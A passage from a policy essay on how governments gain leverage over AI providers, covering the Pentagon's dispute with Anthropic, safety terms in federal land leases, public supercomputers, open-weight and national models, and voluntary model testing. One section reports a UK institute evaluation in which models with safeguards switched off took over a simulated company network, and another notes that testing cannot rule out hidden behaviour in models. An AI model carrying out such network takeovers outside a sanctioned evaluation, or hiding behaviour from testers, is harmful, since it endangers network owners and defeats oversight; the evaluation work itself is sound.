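The Pentagon did not value Claude enough to accept the two limits. It could get models from OpenAI and xAI that its officials considered good enough and that came with fewer conditions.

Anthropic would have failed the third test, verification, even if the Pentagon had signed a contract containing the restrictions. It could not see how the military was using Claude, so it would have depended on officials to follow the contract and on insiders to report violations. The restrictions would still have had some value because military lawyers read contracts, but secrecy would have made a violation very hard to discover.

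The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses gives nearly the opposite results. The Pentagon could leave Anthropic, though not by the deadline it had set. Its contract was worth too little to make Anthropic give way, so Hegseth also threatened the company's sales to other customers. The threat gave Anthropic more to lose, much as the law did in the worked example, but Hegseth acted partly without legal authority, and Anthropic still refused. Anthropic regarded the two limits as part of its reason for existing, and dropping them might also have driven away employees and customers who had chosen the company because of them. A model of bargaining that counts only profit would not have predicted the refusal.

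The Pentagon could verify compliance better than Anthropic could, because it could give a model lawful military tasks and see whether it did them, but tests cannot cover every situation. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyers conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the Pentagon has the same problem with Claude's replacements.

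If the appeals court's ruling stands, a future administration could use the same power to demand safety conditions rather than the removal of a company's limits. A developer that refused to let officials test its model would arguably leave them more uncertain about the product than Anthropic did by stating its restrictions openly. Contractors would have to take such a demand seriously, because they have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

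The precedent could also make developers less frank. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for one kind of work, and the government later cited the company's public comments on the dispute as a reason to distrust it. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A government that rents its models depends on that debate, because the people who build a model are often the first to know where it fails.

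## Public land and public supercomputers as sources of leverage

Besides paying or threatening a provider, a government can bargain with things it owns that AI companies need, especially large sites with room for a power station. In January 2025, the US government planned to ask for safety terms in return for such land, but it dropped the plan six months later.

A government can also own the computers. The US Energy Department has announced two large AI supercomputers with private partners, which might give agencies an alternative when a provider refuses a condition. That depends on which models the agencies could run there and whether they had the staff to run them.

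### Safety terms in a lease

President Joe Biden signed the land plan six days before he left office. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centres capable of training the most advanced models. The companies would own the data centres and pay all the costs, including a market rent. The leases were to include these terms:

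- Security. Tenants would follow government standards for protecting equipment, data and model weights.
- Testing. Tenants would sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, on research and evaluations of models that anyone developed, ran or stored at the site.
- Investors. Tenants would report who was financing the work, and the departments could exclude people they considered a security risk.
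- Government access. Tenants would offer their models for national security work on terms at least as good as the market's, and where feasible in a form that avoided lock-in.
- Small firms. Tenants would plan to let start-ups use computing capacity that they did not need for training advanced models.

The testing term applied to any model that ran at the site, even if the developer had trained it elsewhere. But it set no consequence for a dangerous result, so the institute could have learned what a model could do without being able to stop its release. The obligation fell on the data centre's owner or operator, which might have had no right to hand over a customer's model. The departments could leave out any term they thought inconsistent with national security or the public interest.

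The Department of Energy seems to have moved away from these terms before anyone revoked them. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*, published in April 2025, listed 16 possible sites. The lease terms it described covered who would bear the costs and liabilities but not model testing, though the department did ask whether tenants might share computing power with researchers.

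On 23 July the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) revoked Biden's order. It kept the offer of federal land and added the prospect of loans, grants and tax incentives, but included no terms on evaluating models. The Department of Energy did not ask companies for proposals until September, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Apparently no tenant ever had to accept Biden's terms, and nobody knows how many developers would have.

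### What the government asks for now

The Department of Energy chose four of its sites in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. A year later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the department's nuclear weapons work, picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, but the lease is not final. NNSA (2026) describes a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of on-site generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear power.

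The armed services have made similar offers. Mesch (2025) reported in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* that the Air Force offered land at five bases in October 2025 for data centres. These would be mainly for commercial use, though the Air Force might buy services from them. In March 2026 the Army picked the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for a site at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies will finance, build and run the centres, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The leases will last 50 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

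On 19 November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. Bids are due by 18 January 2027, and the leases would run for 25 years with a possible extension (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026) has the fullest account of the terms.

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Army offer, November 2026 |
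|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | A power plant that can restore the base's supply within an hour and keep it going for 14 days |
| Water | Efficient use counted in a bidder's favour | No net increase in water use |
| Security | Government standards, including for model weights | A preference for isolated campuses built to the standard for Top Secret work |
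| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None reported |
| Government access to models | On market terms or better | None reported |

The Army wants electricity most of all. It will consider a power plant without a data centre, but "proposals for a data center-only will not be considered", according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). In an earlier round for power projects, it required backup power as a condition of the lease and also wanted rent, preferably in the form of improvements to the base, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*.

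The government is willing to attach expensive conditions to its land. Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, calls the 14-day requirement a "strict power-grid catch". It is also easy to verify, since the Army can disconnect a base from the grid and check whether it still has power. The Top Secret standard would make it harder for spies to get into the building, but it would not help the government learn what a model inside could do.

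None of the three chosen companies develops leading AI models, so the government would have to insist, before signing, that each of them pass a testing clause on to its customers.

### What the land is worth to a developer

The government loses little by leaving spare land empty, so it can credibly refuse a tenant. Its leverage depends on how much better the land is than the private sites a developer could use instead. The main advantage is probably that developers can build sooner, because a military base may have room for a power plant and fewer neighbours who object. Such objections are becoming more common. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll cited by Cook, about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area.

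Suppose a federal site lets a developer open six months earlier than it could elsewhere, and those six months are worth $300 million in profit. The developer should accept any set of conditions that costs less than that. Letting government experts test its models would probably cost a small fraction of the $300 million. But a rule that could hold back a new model for months might cost more than the site was worth, in which case the developer would build on private land.

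A company that builds a data centre on a military base cannot move it elsewhere. The government is the landlord in this arrangement, whereas in wartime it made the mistake of putting public factories on contractors' land. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may keep ownership, regulatory authority and inspection rights. The government must still honour the lease, and investors would pay less for other sites if they expected it to add conditions later.

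A safety clause therefore has to be in the lease from the start, but a lease signed in 2027 could run past 2050, and any tests named in it would soon be out of date. It would be better to require the tenant to co-operate with whatever tests the government's experts are using at the time, although a bidder might want a limit on the cost.

### Solstice and Equinox

The Energy Department announced its two AI machines with Nvidia and Oracle on 28 October 2025, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Both are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and was due in 2026. Solstice would have 100,000, more than any other AI machine in the department's laboratories, but had no completion date. It is unclear whether Equinox has kept to schedule.

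Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", but leaves out how the costs are split, who owns the machines and how much computing time the companies would get. The leverage Solstice provides will depend on these details. If Oracle owns it and the department has a right to some of the hours, the department will in effect be a tenant with favorable terms. If the department owns it and Oracle runs it, the arrangement will be closer to that of a wartime tank plant, and the government could change the operator and keep the chips.

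The department will depend on Nvidia either way, because Argonne's researchers plan to use the company's software to train and run models. Nvidia could not take back chips it had sold, but the department would need Nvidia, or a rival with different software, for its next machine.

A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so Solstice would match roughly 230,000 H100s. That is slightly more than Colossus had in March 2025, about five times what El Capitan has, and about a seventh of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

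The largest private projects are now much bigger than Colossus was. If each Blackwell chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, Solstice would use around 200 megawatts. Amentum's proposed data centre would use five times as much. SB Energy has proposed a campus in Ohio that would use 10 gigawatts, 50 times as much as Solstice, on and around a former uranium plant that was among the Energy Department's 16 possible sites. Neither project is finished, but Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading machines doubles every nine months, and if that trend holds, Solstice would also be only about a fifth as powerful as the leader by the end of 2026.

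Solstice would also be expensive. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $35,000 per chip. At that price, Solstice would cost $3.5 billion, more than the $2.8 billion a year that Denford and colleagues found in federal AI contracts. Its Blackwell chips would probably cost more than the older chips in Colossus.

Argonne intends the machines for scientific research, so an agency that turned to them after a dispute with its chatbot provider would have to take computing time from scientists. The agency would also need approval to put sensitive records on them. A smaller machine that ran models only for government staff would be cheaper and would make an agency's threat to leave its provider more believable.

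### Running an open-weight model

A government that owns a supercomputer but has no leading model of its own must run an open-weight one, unless a developer agrees to install a closed model there. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

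A six-month delay hardly matters for summarising documents or answering staff questions. The Pentagon spent longer than that replacing Claude. The delay matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

Once an agency has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot switch the model off, alter it or raise its price. An agency could even use Ergo to leave Amazon's cloud. But the developer can stop publishing new versions, and then the agency's alternative would fall further behind newer models every month. American agencies may also distrust Kimi because it is Chinese, and testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour in any model.

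In the worked example, the locked-in agency was 40 better off with its current provider. Suppose it could instead run an open-weight model worth 85 to it, with running costs of 45 and moving costs of 5. It could also meet its own safety condition, worth 15, so it would be 50 better off and its threat to leave would be believable. If its staff could not keep the system working well, the model might be worth only 65. The agency would then be 30 better off, less than the 40 it has now, and the provider could ignore the threat.

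### What it takes to build a model

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out what governments need to build a large language model or adapt someone else's. Some of these researchers led work on Switzerland's Apertus or Singapore's SEA-LION, so they know the practical problems well, but they may also favour building more than a purchasing office would.

The Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch after the country opened Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. The largest version needed about 6 million chip-hours, or two months on 4,096 chips. At $2 an hour, roughly the rate implied by the figures for Olmo, an American open model, the final training run alone would cost $12 million. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that all the computing for a model, including failed experiments, is 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run, which would bring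 the total to between $14 million and $48 million before salaries.

Singapore's team began in the same way with two small models, partly because the licence for Meta's first Llama model did not allow commercial use. It later switched to adapting other developers' open-weight models. Its 70-billion-parameter version of Llama for South-East Asian languages took about 76,000 chip-hours, nearly 80 times less than Apertus, which would cost about $150,000 at the same hourly price. The team then moved to a smaller model because people in the region wanted one that was cheaper to run.

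Skilled staff are harder to get than chips. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead engineer can delay an advanced model by months or years, and that nobody sells ready-made software for training at the largest scale. Hardware failures also need constant attention. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours.

Running an existing model takes fewer specialists, but an agency still has to secure it, update it and check its answers. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot that gave legal advice, then shut it down because the advice was unreliable.

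Lu and colleagues think a national model can strengthen a government's position with foreign providers. This is plausible, but neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its agencies to use the national model, and both countries also use commercial models. Providers would have more reason to improve their terms if agencies had already moved some real work to Apertus or SEA-LION and shown that they could move more.

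### Testing without owning the machines

A government can learn what a private model can do without owning a computer comparable to the one that trained it. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The American center succeeded the AI Safety Institute in Biden's order. In August 2024, the earlier institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

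The British institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weak point. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

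The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. This information is useful to any government with networks to protect.

The institute ran the models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer normally cannot do with a closed model. If the institute had used the public versions and a model had refused to attack the network, the testers could not easily have told whether it was incapable or its safeguards had stopped it. The test therefore depended much more on OpenAI's co-operation, and on experts who could build a realistic network, than on public computing power.

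OpenAI could have refused. Neither Britain nor the United States has a general law requiring developers to hand over a model for such tests. After a refusal, the institute could still test the publicly sold product and look for ways around its safeguards, but it would learn less, and later. It could also publicise the refusal, which might embarrass a company that presents itself as responsible. The institute would need no permission to test an open-weight model, only a suitable machine, so even a modest public supercomputer is useful for that work.

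Another weakness of voluntary testing is that testers who need a developer's permission to test its next model may hesitate to criticise the current one. FedRAMP's assessors similarly had reason not to upset the cloud companies that paid them. There is no sign that the British institute softened its findings about OpenAI, and the developers do not pay it. But OpenAI had already rated the models as dangerous, so the report did not contradict the company and was an easier test of the arrangement than one that did.

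Biden's lease terms would have made this kind of permission mandatory, at least for companies that used federal land. An agency could do the same in a purchasing contract. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses, even if the developer needs neither public land nor public customers.

### Should governments build public AI?

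Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, argue for "public AI", meaning models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that anyone can use. They argue mainly that officials who build AI gain practical experience they cannot get from regulating it. That experience would help with verification, much as the Navy expected its aircraft factory to help it judge prices.

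They also expect public models to help people outside the government. Researchers could study a large model's internals, which private developers rarely allow. Citizens could influence how the model worked through hearings or votes. Businesses that relied on AI would have an alternative if a private developer suddenly changed its policies.

Vincent and colleagues admit that people will ignore a public model unless it is good enough to compete with private ones. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 market survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 per cent of the market for selling businesses access to models. A government that tried to match them would have to keep buying new chips and paying very high salaries. It would also face claims for harm its model caused, and would have to stop criminals from misusing a service meant to be open to everyone.

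A testing institute can provide some of the same experience for much less money, but it would not give an agency an alternative service if its provider refused a condition. An adapted open-weight model on a medium-sized public machine would provide one, at a cost closer to Singapore's than to OpenAI's. This seems a better use of limited money than trying to build the world's best model.

The most serious objection is that the government itself might misuse public AI. Lu and colleagues say one advantage of a government having its own model is that it can set the rules for political neutrality and decide how the model treats history and national identity. A government could use the same control for propaganda, and could use its own machines for surveillance that a provider would refuse to support. If it ran an open-weight model on a public computer, no company could cut off the service, as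 Microsoft did with Unit 8200, or hold out for contractual limits, as Anthropic did.

That check was never very strong, since Unit 8200 planned to move to another cloud and the Pentagon found other suppliers. It also depends on the views of whoever runs the company. Courts and legislatures are better placed to limit what a government does with AI, but they need to know what it is doing. A public system could have an independent inspector, like the one Congress created for nuclear weapons sites, with a right to see the usage logs. The inspector could see much more than Anthropic could see of Claude's military use, if the law required agencies to keep the logs and did not let them exempt secret work.
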